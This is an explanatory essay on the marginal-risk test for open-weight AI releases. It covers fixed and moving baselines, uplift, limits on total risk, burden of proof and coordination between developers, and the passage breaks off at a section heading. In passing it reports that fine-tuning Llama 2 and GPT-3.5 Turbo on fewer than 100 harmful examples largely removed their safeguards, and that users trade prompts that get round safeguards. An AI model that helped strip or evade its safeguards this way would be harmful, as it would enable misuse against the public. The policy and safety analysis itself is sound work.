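# Value judgments in the marginal-risk test for open-weight AI models

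## What marginal risk measures

The marginal-risk test is a way to judge the danger of releasing an AI model to the public by estimating how much harm the release would add to the harm that would happen anyway. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere proposed it in late 2023 for open-weight releases, in which the developer hands out the model itself. A US government agency, several AI companies and an international scientific report have since adopted it. Its defenders present it as a neutral way to argue from evidence. Critics reply that applying it first requires value judgments about what to compare the release with, who has to prove what, how small increases add up, and whose harms and benefits count.

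### Open-weight and closed models

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, explains in its report on openly released models that training sets these weights by running the model through many examples. Anyone with the weights and hardware strong enough to run them has a working copy of the model.

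An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, usually a website or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), so the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) places models on a gradient from closed to open. Google DeepMind's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, is at the closed end, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4, which the public could query but not inspect. Meta's Llama 2 is more open because its weights could be downloaded, and GPT-NeoX is more open still because the non-profit group EleutherAI published its weights, data and code without restrictions on use. The line between closed and open falls where the weights become available. Many people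 call every model past that line "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, because every download is a complete copy. Removing the files from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, stops new downloads from that site, but anyone who already has the files can keep them and pass them on. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but in March 2023 copies quickly leaked to the public. The French company Mistral AI went further and published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes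 that there is no way to make sure existing copies receive safety updates.

The same loss of control affects safeguards, the measures a developer takes to prevent misuse or theft of a model. A user with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests, then share the altered version. Users of closed models also trade prompts that get around safeguards, but the developer can respond by blocking an account, tightening a filter or switching the model off. Some control remains after an open release, because very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where, NTIA observes, legal demands have more effect than on a private machine.

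### The difference and the total

Risk in this debate usually means expected harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm to people. Multiply the two for each possible harm, add up the products, and the result is the absolute risk: the total expected harm in a given situation, from all sources. Write R for that total. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

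marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

The baseline is the comparison situation, the world from which the assessor measures.

An invented case shows why the difference and the total can lead to such different conclusions. Suppose someone releases a model that criminals can use for email fraud and faked intimate images, and that we could count the expected victims per year.

| Harm | Baseline | With the release | Marginal risk |
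|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 100,000 | 100,010 | 10 |
| Faked intimate images | 20 | 420 | 400 |

The release adds only one fraud victim for every ten thousand, yet fraud remains by far the larger problem. The release accounts for almost all of the faked-image total, but that total is still less than half a percent of the fraud figure. Marginal risk therefore does not show how safe a situation is or how large the total harm is. "Marginal" has its economic sense here, what one more unit adds, rather than the everyday sense of "negligible". Marginal risk can also be negative. The *International AI Safety Report* defines the concept so that a release may increase or decrease a given risk, and a decrease would follow if, say, defenders benefited more from a model than attackers did.

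The result of the subtraction depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The most important distinction for what follows comes from Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A fixed baseline, which they call "pre-AI", does not change; the technology of 2023 is an example. A moving baseline, which they call "post-AI", includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as developers release more of them. If, in the faked-images example, an older model already on the internet had by itself raised the number of victims from 20 to 400, the marginal risk would still be 400 against the fixed baseline but only 20 against the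 moving one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, contrasts "marginal" assessments with static historical standards, which ties the word to moving baselines. Here it covers both kinds.

Nobody can look up these totals, so analysts build them from parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one approach, in which analysts first estimate the risk without language models from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimate how much the models add. One input is uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task when given a model. Researchers measure it by comparing people with and without the model. Uplift differs from marginal risk because a model could double a novice's score on a laboratory task yet add almost no expected harm, if hardly anyone wants to do the task or if novices still fail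 at a later stage of the crime.

The dispute also involves two terms that are not part of the subtraction. A risk limit is a stated level of total risk that no series of releases may exceed. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Where the test came from

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the brief by Bommasani and colleagues on 13 December 2023, when governments were deciding how to treat open models. A US executive order had just called for a report to the President on open models, and European Union negotiators had agreed to exempt some of these models from parts of the AI Act. Several studies had claimed that open models could help people produce disinformation, phishing emails, cyberweapons and bioweapons.

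Bommasani and colleagues objected that these studies lacked a comparison. They argued that a model that gives out dangerous facts about a pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. They asked how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines, and for most kinds of misuse they found little rigorous evidence either way. The harm from open models was better documented for sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

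The brief posed the question without giving a procedure for answering it. That came on 27 February 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors from universities, companies and civil society published the full paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, restricted the test to intentional misuse and borrowed its form from threat modelling in computer security, the practice of writing down who might attack a system, by what means and against which defences. ("Foundation models" are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular uses.)

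### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for two misuses of models: finding exploitable flaws in software, and turning photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent.

The assessor first defines the threat by naming the misuse, describing how someone would carry it out, and identifying who would do it, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different means. "Cybersecurity risk" is too broad, because finding flaws in existing code and writing malware are separate threats that need separate analyses. For the images, the likely offenders are individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.

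The next element is the existing risk, the level of harm without open models. Attackers have long searched for software flaws with automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks. People also made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used cruder techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

The third step is to assess existing defences. Software owners layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system, and they pay outsiders who report flaws. There are fewer defences against the images. Platforms can take down known images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates the removals, but the software for making such images is widely available.

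The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only at this step. Such evidence shows that open models add something that existing tools did not supply and existing defences do not stop. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that a closed model would be much better at refusing such users, since a request to find bugs in code reads the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner. For the images, the evidence was clear: users could fine-tune an open model on a particular person, people without technical skill could then use the result, and there were real victims. At this step, Kapoor and colleagues also allow baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones, such as the developer having offered the same model only through an API.

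The fifth step is to assess how easy it is to defend against any new risk. Defences adapt to threats, and models can help build those defences. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer. The images are harder to combat because the models that produce them run on a phone or a laptop. The practical target is therefore the distribution of the images and of models specially tuned to make them.

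Last, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. The favourable assessment of the risk from software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Both conclusions describe early 2024, and the one on software holds only as long as the assumptions just listed do. They also compared seven earlier studies of misuse with the six steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

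In the subtraction, the threat determines which harm the assessor counts. Existing risk and existing defences together give R(baseline), while the evidence of marginal risk and the ease of defence give R(with the release). The ease of defence makes the result depend on the date, because a release may be dangerous in its first month and much less so after a year of repairs. An assessor who reports a single figure has therefore chosen a date, even if they don't state it.

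### Three meanings of "neutral"

When people call this procedure neutral they may be claiming any of three things.

They may mean that it favours no party. The assessor asks the same questions about every release, whoever the developer is, and can reach either answer. The two examples above at least appear to fit this description, since the same six steps lead to "low" for one misuse and "considerable" for the other.

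They may mean that it contains no value judgment. If so, two assessors who agree on all the facts must arrive at the same figure, however differently they feel about open software, corporate power or remote catastrophes, and they can disagree only if one of them has missed or misread some evidence.

Or they may mean that a developer can decide whether to publish a model, and a regulator whether to object, from the marginal risk alone. Kapoor and colleagues say outright that their framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions, but people who cite a low marginal risk as a reason not to restrict open models often argue as if marginal risk were enough.

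One of these three claims can be true while another is false. Criminal courts apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt impartially, to every prosecutor and defendant, but the standard rests on a judgment that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. A thermometer reading involves no value judgment, but it is not enough to decide whether a school should close in a heatwave. An argument that the marginal-risk test treats Meta and its critics alike therefore leaves open whether value judgments enter the figure and whether the figure is enough to act on. Each claim is examined separately below.

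## The case for marginal risk as a neutral test

### What a restriction can prevent

Defenders of the marginal-risk test argue that a rule keeping a model's weights closed can prevent only the harm that the release would have added. If a fraudster would otherwise have written the same email with an older model, the rule saves no victim, yet researchers and small firms still lose the new model. In the invented email-fraud case, a ban would spare 10 of the 100,010 people defrauded each year. Defenders conclude that the marginal risk is the most harm a restriction can prevent, and so should be weighed against the losses the restriction causes.

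The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties non-profit, put this argument to NTIA in March 2024, when the agency was gathering comments for its report on open models. CDT (2024) wanted evidence of the likelihood and severity of marginal risks before any broad restriction, partly on legal grounds. US appeals courts have treated software code as expression protected by the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, the court required the government to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation would in fact relieve them. The government lost, although the court accepted that criminals could use encryption to hide from surveillance.

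Requiring a regulation to relieve the harm comes close to requiring a marginal-risk assessment, since the regulation relieves nothing if the harm would happen anyway. CDT acknowledged that courts might treat weights differently from code because humans can't read weights. The legal rule also reflects a choice to protect the publisher until the government has made its case. A country with a different tradition could accept the same method of measuring marginal risk but put the burden of proof on the publisher.

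The argument also affects where governments should act. CDT argued that the main obstacle to a biological attack is getting the materials and doing the laboratory work, not finding the information. If so, withholding a model that explains a pathogen prevents little, and screening orders for synthetic DNA may prevent much more. Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission that 21 researchers signed in a personal capacity, asked anyone who claims that open models are uniquely dangerous to show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models.

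Closed models are on that list because their safeguards fail too. CDT cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's own API, the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples. This largely undid the safeguards of both models. An assessor therefore can't assume that a closed release of the same model would have caused no harm.

Calling a risk "marginal" does not imply that the harm is small, though people often hear the word that way. In early 2024 voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The calls were serious, but whoever made them used a closed tool from the company ElevenLabs, so they are not evidence of marginal risk from open models. Kapoor and colleagues also called the marginal risk from faked sexual images "considerable," which would be a contradiction if "marginal" meant negligible.

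### What researchers can measure

Defenders add that a difference in risk is easier to measure than total risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for calculating their absolute probability. Comparing two probabilities can still be informative when both are uncertain.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system, a different problem from releasing weights but one with the same structure. In its example, two people score every application to an organisation, and a third steps in when the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the scorers with a language model. Nobody knows which of the old scores were correct, so nobody can calculate an error rate for either arrangement. The organisation can still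 run both arrangements on the same applications, check how stable the scores are and look at the cases where they disagree. Chen and colleagues consider limits on absolute risk "rarely workable in practice", because the truth about outcomes may be unknowable, arrive years late or cost too much to establish.

How much the subtraction helps depends on which risks appear in both totals. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether releasing a model makes biological attacks by novices more likely. If the release does not affect state weapons programmes or laboratory accidents, they contribute the same amount to both totals and cancel out. The assessor does not have to estimate them, which is an advantage over measuring absolute risk.

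Marginal risk still depends on factors that multiply it, such as the number of attempts. If 10 of 100 novices in a trial complete a dangerous task without the model and 15 of 100 complete it with the model, the model raises the success rate by half, however many people attempt the crime. But the expected number of additional successes is the number of attempts multiplied by 0.05, which is 0.1 a year if two people attempt the crime annually and 100 if two thousand do. To calculate expected harm, the assessor also needs the number of victims per attack. The trial measures neither attempts nor victims, so the assessor must rely on judgment for both, and for rare catastrophes the figures are largely guesswork.

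The measurability argument is strongest for common harms, where police or hospitals already count victims, and weaker for the catastrophes that the test's defenders usually cite as the reason to prefer measuring differences in risk. Even the measurable factor is often left unmeasured. Tse and colleagues, who believe the marginal-risk test helps resolve the debate over open weights, report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline.

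### A precedent in transport

Other industries already judge safety by comparison. European transport regulation has a principle known as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 article by Tchiehe and Gauthier, describe it as the rule that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a railway's signalling led to four expected deaths a year, for example, an operator who wanted to replace it would have to show that the new signals would lead to no more than four, rather than that they met some ideal standard of safety.

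In the notation used for marginal risk, GAMAB requires that R(new system) − R(existing system) be zero or less. It is a useful precedent for defenders of the marginal-risk test because it shows that regulators can judge a difference in risk without first settling how much total risk a society should bear.

Under GAMAB, though, a system that adds any risk overall fails. The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues set no such threshold, so an assessor can use them to find how much risk a model adds without learning whether the developer may release it.

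A railway also removes its old signals when it installs new ones. An open-weight model is usually added to the models people already have, and nobody can remove it later. If a new model leads to four deaths a year and the old one continues to cause four, the total is eight, even though the new model is as safe as the old one. GAMAB would transfer to open weights only if the assessor compared the whole situation before and after the release. Few releases with any potential for misuse would then pass, unless their benefits to defenders offset the added harm.

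The baselines also differ in whether people have accepted them. A railway's existing signals have usually satisfied a regulator. Chen and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that people already tolerate the risk of the existing process. It is much less clear that anyone has accepted the present level of AI-assisted fraud, or the models that contribute to it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

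### Stating the threat

Much of the early dispute over open models was between people answering different questions. Some asked whether a model could describe a pathogen, others whether it provided anything beyond what was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues designed their first step, naming the threat and the attacker, to prevent this. One of the co-authors wrote in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, published the same day as the paper, that earlier studies had covered different parts of the framework under different assumptions, and that setting these out would clarify the disagreements.

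Targeted phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal email to trick a particular victim, shows how this can work. A study may show that a language model can write such emails cheaply, but they still have to get past spam filters, which catch suspicious messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A closed model may also have no reason to refuse to write them, because the text of a phishing email is often harmless and only the link is malicious. A critic can answer that a company running a closed service sees thousands of requests from the same account and can spot a pattern that no single email reveals. The two sides then disagree about how well account monitoring catches phishing, which researchers could test.

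This seems to be the most secure part of the defenders' case. It does not require a precise figure, and it is as useful to critics of open release as to supporters. Its limits appear when people disagree about which threats deserve attention. The Open Source Initiative article expresses hope for a debate grounded in "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios", but someone who worries mainly about the models of two years from now will not consider that a neutral starting point.

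### Two results from 2024

The two worked applications of 2024 are evidence that the test is more than a device for defending open models. The marginal risk came out low for software flaws but considerable for sexual images made without consent. The co-authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models, so the finding on images ran against the interests of several of them.

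A third case, reported by Stanford HAI, supports the same conclusion. Kapoor and colleagues judged only one of seven earlier studies complete. That study, published by David Thiel and colleagues in 2023, dealt with sexual images of children and found marginal risks from open models that existing defences did not adequately address. Kapoor and colleagues added that the gaps in the other six studies did not make them wrong, but meant that they could not establish an increased risk on their own.

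The findings support the claim that the test favours no party, but the recommendations varied less. For the images, Kapoor and colleagues wanted a crackdown on specially tuned models, not on the general models behind them, and Stanford HAI likewise suggested that the best places to intervene might be downstream of the weights. Both may well have been right about what was practical in 2024. But neither group proposed withholding the weights of general-purpose models, despite a finding of considerable marginal risk, so the two applications do not show how large a marginal risk would have to be before the test's defenders would oppose a release.

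### Whether defenders still have the better tools

The low figure for software flaws is now a historical result, and it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools than attackers had. Without such an advantage, defenders are in a poor position, because an attacker needs only one working flaw and the defender has to deal with all of them. Kapoor and colleagues expected the advantage to last partly because defenders can see inside their own systems and monitor them for attacks, whichever model they use.

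The most favourable evidence from 2026 concerns a closed model. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model for finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

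That last figure overstates the improvement, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit six flaws when firms disclose 100, and still exploit six when firms disclose 300, the share falls from 6% to 2%. Mosk found that defenders uncovered many more flaws and that attackers did not exploit the additional ones. This supports the 2024 assumption in cases where a developer gives defenders a head start, which an immediate open release of the same model would remove. But the head start also left firms outside the group, and in other countries, without the tool, a drawback that supporters of openness will recognise.

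When attackers and defenders have the same models, it is less clear which side has the advantage. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight and closed models on five pieces of non-public software, so that the models could not rely on published fixes. The models scored higher at repairing flaws than at exploiting them in two of the five environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals after a defender had blocked the first exploit, another succeeded. Five environments are too few for a general conclusion, and the intervals were not independent, but the results do not support the idea that defenders automatically have the advantage.

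The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but notes a disadvantage for defenders. A hospital or power company needs assurance that a tool is reliable before using it, and there are no standard methods for providing that assurance, while attackers can just try the tool. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the gap in capability between open-weight and leading closed models has narrowed considerably, which shortens any head start that restricted access provides. An assessor who wanted to call the marginal risk low today would have to make a new argument for the particular software and release.

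### What the defenders concede

CDT concedes that open and closed releases differ in a way that matters for safety. After the Biden calls, ElevenLabs blocked the user responsible, and after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in 2024, Microsoft adjusted the filters on the tool that produced them. The publisher of an open model can do neither. CDT also says that future open models may create a material marginal risk, and it wants the government to develop ways to detect when one does. But detection cannot prevent the release of a model that is already public.

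Kapoor and colleagues also concede that three gaps make their framework an incomplete guide to release decisions. It covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of. It does not count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, and it provides no way to weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk. A developer with a sound estimate of the marginal risk would still have to decide how much benefit could justify it.

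## The case for adding a limit on total risk, and the case for rejecting the test

Two groups of critics argue that estimating a model's marginal risk does not settle whether to release it. One group would keep the test but add a limit on total risk, so that a regulator could refuse even a small increase once the total was too high. The other would drop the test for grave harms because they do not think one developer's recklessness can excuse another's.

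### A limit on the total

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 records a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure of the dangers of openness, since using it helps keep restrictions proportionate. But the report endorses the test only if companies or regulators first establish "a stable tolerable risk threshold" to compare the marginal risk with. Otherwise, small increases in risk could add up until someone released an unacceptably dangerous model.

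For that purpose the threshold has to apply to the total:

R(baseline) + marginal risk ≤ risk limit

In the invented email-fraud case, a release adds 10 victims a year to an existing 100,000. If a government set a limit of 110,000 victims a year, the release would be well within it. But if the existing total were 109,995, a release with the same marginal risk would exceed the limit. An assessor who knows only that the model adds 10 victims can't tell whether releasing it would break the limit.

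The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the test as one approach and warns again that small increases in risk can compound. It also defines marginal risk differently from the 2025 report, which gave existing non-AI technology as its example of a baseline. The 2026 definition measures the increase over "existing models or other technologies", which suggests that the baseline moves as new models are released. A moving baseline makes a limit on total risk more necessary, because an assessor who compares each model only with the latest ones doesn't measure how far total risk has risen.

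A company that measures risk from a fixed baseline can see how much it has grown, but still has to decide how much growth is too much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that marginal assessment permits "risk creep", but also that the only company keeping to a static standard, such as the 2023 level, could fall behind less careful rivals, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current level across the industry. That doesn't settle how much risk is too much either, since the whole industry could be too lax.

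*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a limit that avoids some of the difficulty. For dangers that AI makes worse rather than creates, such as cyberattacks, it recommends that thresholds usually apply to the increase AI causes, stated in absolute numbers. The same percentage increase can mean very different numbers of deaths. If a country had 100,000 heart-attack deaths and two shark deaths a year, a 5% rise in each would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and 0.1 more from sharks.

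With a fixed baseline, a limit on marginal risk is also a limit on total risk. If 100,000 people would fall for email fraud in a world without AI, limiting AI's combined contribution to 10,000 more victims is the same as limiting the total to 110,000. With a moving baseline, a limit on marginal risk doesn't limit the total, because the count of additional victims restarts after every release.

### What other industries limit

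Numerical limits on risk are common in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers usually apply the ALARP principle, which requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

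These limits show that a regulator can put a number on tolerable danger, but they apply to each flight-hour or each plant. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year, a failure rate of one per billion flight-hours means one such failure every ten years on average. If they fly twice as much, it means one every five years, and the aviation rule permits that increase. A limit on the total risk from open-weight models would be more like a fishing quota, which limits the catch of the whole fleet however many boats go out.

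AI companies have mostly chosen a third kind of rule, the capability threshold, a level of performance that triggers extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", for a scenario where the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for proficiency more easily than they can estimate deaths. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds are only a proxy for risk, since they often leave out who is likely to attack and under what conditions. Capability thresholds also don't limit total risk, because any number of models can stay just below the threshold.

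### Who would set it

At present, companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises companies for setting thresholds ad hoc, with little justification. Because the thresholds are hard to compare, a company can claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors' while releasing models faster or more widely. The paper proposes common risk thresholds as a remedy.

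*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests defining categories of expected harm and fixing the response to each in advance. A developer would then know before training a model what would follow from a bad result, and would find it harder to relax the standard after seeing one. But someone would still have to decide where each category begins and ends.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, accepts that setting such a limit is a job for public debate and appropriate governance structures, since it involves "societal values, ethical frameworks, and democratic decision-making". Legislatures and the regulators answerable to them are the obvious candidates. They may disagree, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that acceptable thresholds may vary by region. But anyone in the world can download open weights, so people in a country with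 a strict limit would also bear the risk of releases that a more tolerant country had allowed.

Supporters of a limit acknowledge that it involves value judgments. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites as a model, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Putting those two outcomes in the same class is a judgment that no measurement could settle. A limit on the risk from AI models would require the same sort of judgment, and a view on how much danger people should accept in exchange for cheaper software, faster research or less dependence on a few large companies.

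A limit on total risk also raises the question of how to divide the allowance fairly among developers. Fishing authorities divide their quota between boats and can divide it differently next year. With open weights, the first developers could use up most of the allowance, and regulators couldn't take it back because released models can't be recalled. A university with a useful and fairly safe model might then have to keep it closed because a careless company had published first. Regulators could reserve part of the allowance for latecomers or for models of special public value, but either choice would favour some developers over others.

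### Whether anyone could enforce it

The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate total risk well enough to know when a release would exceed it. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components fail. The Forum explains that AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any figures often come from consulting experts. The companies' thresholds are no more precise. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use about biological weapons, identifies the right worry but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

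Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one expected death a year from some kind of attack, and competent experts put the total anywhere between 0.01 and 50. The result then depends on which estimate the regulator believes, or on the burden of proof. Difficulties like this led Chen and colleagues to prefer comparisons.

The objection is weaker for harms that police already count, such as fraud. A government could set a limit and notice within a year or two if the total had passed it, although it would still have to work out how much of the rise was due to AI. For loss of control over an AI system, marginal risk is no easier to estimate than total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that such scenarios have no baseline without AI, so R(baseline) is zero when measured from a world without AI, and the marginal risk equals the total risk. The objection is strongest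 for rare catastrophes that were possible before AI, such as a biological attack by a small group, because researchers may learn something about the difference a model makes while knowing very little about the total.

A regulator can also allow for uncertainty when setting the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises leaving a margin of safety, particularly for open-weight releases, because almost all current safeguards are unreliable. It suggests setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. If a test result's uncertainty range overlaps the threshold, the developer should test a larger sample. For example, if experts complete a dangerous laboratory task 80% of the time, the threshold would be 40%. If novices using the model succeed 35% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 25% to 45%, the developer would have to run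 a larger trial before publishing the weights.

That rule is enforceable, but it limits only what each model can do, so a regulator would still need a rough idea of how many such models the world can tolerate. The margin will also keep some harmless models closed.

If total risk exceeded the limit, it would be hard to bring back down. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can do this by withdrawing a closed model, but with open weights the reduction has to come from other measures, such as better software security or tighter control of laboratory materials. This seems a good reason to set a low limit early, even if the first figure is crude.

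### Other people's recklessness

A more radical criticism is that the test is the wrong standard for grave harms. On this view, a developer whose model might contribute to millions of deaths has to justify that danger, and cannot do so by pointing to similar risks that other companies have taken.

The standard illustration is a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its director learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Hardly anyone would say this makes the director's conduct acceptable.

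The laboratory example is persuasive, but the second laboratory would also fail a correct marginal-risk assessment. With one laboratory, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1%. With two, if their accidents are independent, it is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. Over a year, the second laboratory raises the chance from about 11% to about 21%. The example refutes only the careless inference from "others are doing it" to "my contribution is small".

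The inference is sounder when the danger is already widespread. If a virus is circulating everywhere, another leak of the same strain adds little. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason similarly that one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study may add relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen adds a new risk. They add that such research is strictly regulated, unlike frontier AI. An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded is closer to the circulating virus than to the leaky laboratory. Tse and colleagues accordingly regard the added risk as minimal when an open model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

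Critics who reject the test can accept all of this and still object. An arms dealer who supplies a warlord may be right that a rival would have made the sale, yet most people would hold him responsible for the weapons he sold. These critics may grant that "someone else would have done it" has some force as an excuse for small matters, such as driving slightly over the speed limit to keep up with traffic, but they deny that it has any when the possible harm is mass death. Some courts also reject this excuse when several companies contributed to the same injury.

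Defenders of the test reply that governments routinely consider marginal effects. A health ministry deciding where to build a clinic asks how many more patients it would treat there, which doesn't imply that existing disease is acceptable. Withholding a model that adds no risk may protect nobody. Defenders add that developers seldom justify their work by its low marginal risk. They usually argue from its benefits, believing that it makes a good future more likely. Critics answer that they object to the test as an accepted standard, because it gives reckless developers the same permission as well-meaning ones.

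Both sides have a point, partly because one is thinking of developers and the other of regulators. The arms dealer's case concerns what a developer may do, and a developer's responsibility might not depend on what rivals would have done. A regulator can ask what banning a release would prevent without excusing anyone. Whether a developer should think like the arms dealer's critics or like the ministry is a moral question. Someone who cares only about outcomes will answer it differently from someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever others do.

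The defenders' reply also depends on the release changing nothing. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this is true only if criminals know about the existing dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A famous company's copy of an obscure model could therefore add a good deal of risk, simply because more people would hear of it.

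### What the test takes for granted

The same critics also object that the test discourages cooperation, because each assessor treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing either or both would lead to 100 victims a year, because criminals need only one. If each company expects the other to release its model, each calculates its own marginal risk as zero. Both then release their models, and 100 people a year suffer harm that the companies could have prevented by agreeing not to release them.

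The outcome depends on whether the baseline includes models that competitors have yto release. If each company had counted only models already available, all 100 victims would have counted against the first to publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, since rewritten, allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was merely "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protection. So the objection applies only to some versions of the test, but companies have adopted such versions.

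The companies know they face a problem of cooperation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy states that some protections are effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. Such statements can support a call for common rules, but a company can also use them to justify not adopting protections before others do.

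The test allows cooperation, and some companies have tried to include it in their policies. In the same Anthropic policy, the company promised that if it lowered its safeguards in response to a rival, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 required it to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. These clauses are evidence against the charge that the companies ignored the problem, but they would do little for the 100 victims, since neither a public admission nor a slightly better safeguard stops the other company from publishing.

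Governments, by contrast, can change what the other developers do. A regulator gives up this power, its most useful one, if it assesses one release while assuming that all the others will go ahead. It could instead compare letting everyone publish such models with letting nobody publish them, and the marginal risk of permission would then be 100 victims rather than zero. This still means subtracting the risk in one situation from the risk in another, so the coordination objection may be a stronger argument against a bad choice of comparison than against comparison itself. A ban on publishing their weights would have to cover almost every capable developer, because a single release by a hold-out is permanent. Even so, governments and developers have reached some agreements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that 27 nations and the European Union signed a statement at the 2024 Seoul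 summit, where 16 developers also signed safety commitments, but the thresholds that followed are mostly qualitative.

### Where the two criticisms part

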